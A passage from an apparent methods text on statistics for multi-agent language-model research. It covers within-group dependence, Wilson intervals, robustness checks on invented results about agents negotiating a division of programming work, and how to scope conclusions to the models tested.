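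Zheng and colleagues' main result is that agents' answers to the questionnaire changed more after a discussion than without one. Each agent could have changed separately, so this doesn't by itself show that the agents depended on one another. Agents that wrote about as much text alone showed roughly three-quarters of the extra change. The relevant evidence is the correlations within groups, which ranged from slightly negative to 0.13. The argument for counting each group as one observation is therefore based mainly on how a shared conversation works.

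Dependence can be far stronger when agents react directly to one another. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's 75-point drop in the Prisoner's Dilemma runs from 62 to 88. Each condition contained 600 choices (30 games, two agents, ten rounds). If those choices had been independent, the margin would have been about plus or minus 3.5 points instead of 13. Ye and colleagues correctly used the game as their unit of analysis.

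Ignoring this kind of dependence can produce false findings. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) re-examined 65 statistical associations in conversations between people and language models. All were significant when the analysis treated each turn as independent, but 30 lost significance when it accounted for links between turns. The share will differ elsewhere, because one person supplied 79% of that data and hardly any associations lost significance in three public dialogue datasets.

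Thirty runs also call for a suitable interval. The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a width of zero if all 30 runs succeed, as if failure were impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are usually too narrow for small samples. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*,

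$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. For 30 successes out of 30, it runs from 89% to 100%.

#### Varying the set-up

The researcher now changes one thing at a time and runs 30 new conversations for each change. These are the invented results:

| Condition | Successful runs | 95% Wilson interval | Reading |
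|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% | Typical |
| Reworded prompt | 22 of 30 | 56% to 86% | Typical |
| Different speaking order | 23 of 30 | 59% to 88% | Typical |
| Different names | 25 of 30 | 66% to 93% | Typical |
| Eight agents, 24 functions | 18 of 30 | 42% to 75% | Undecided |
| Another model | 9 of 30 | 17% to 48% | Untypical |

After rewording, 22 runs succeeded. A 95% interval for the difference from the original extends from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 15, so wording may still have an effect. The result shows only that most runs still succeed, which is all the claim requires. The fall with the other model is much clearer, between 25 and 67 points.

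For groups of eight, the researcher needs more data. If the success rate stayed at 60%, even 100 runs would barely put the interval above 50%, at 50.2% to 69%. Chance will also leave some results undecided. If the true rate is 80% in every condition, about 6% of batches of 30 runs will still have fewer than 21 successes.

#### Reaching the verdict

Wording, speaking order and names should not affect whether agents negotiate, and the behaviour persisted through all three changes. It disappeared when the model changed, so the claim isn't robust. For a claim about how certain AI agents behave, the model is part of the subject, and the verdict is *scope-limited*. If the researcher had used the agents to simulate human engineers, the model would be only a tool, and the same results would make the claim *implementation-sensitive*. Because the verdict depends on whether the model is treated as part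 of the subject or as a tool, the researcher has to justify that choice before seeing the results.

The researcher may then claim that groups of four agents running on the first model usually negotiated a division of this programming task without being told to, and that this result held under one rewording, one change of speaking order and one change of names. The claim should mention that groups running on a second model did so in only 9 of 30 runs and that the result for groups of eight is undecided.

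The results don't support the general claim that language model agents negotiate a division of labour, because the runs are repeated observations of only two models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends limiting such conclusions to the models tested. The results also don't show that the agents would negotiate over a task that is harder to split than 12 separate functions.

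### When a behaviour needs the prompt

Suppose the researcher now adds the sentence "Agree on who does what before you start" to the second model's prompt, and its successes rise from 9 of 30 to 28 of 30 (also invented). This result is no longer evidence of emergent behaviour, because the prompt tells the agents to negotiate. They are still negotiating, though, since they make proposals, keep to their agreements and rarely write the same function twice.

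A developer can rely on such a behaviour if they know what it depends on. They can keep the sentence in the prompt, tell colleagues not to delete it, and repeat the 30 runs whenever the model changes. If they don't know, they can break the system with an edit that looks harmless. For example, someone who tidied GPT-5.2's persona into bullet points would have had no reason to expect the agents to stop cooperating.
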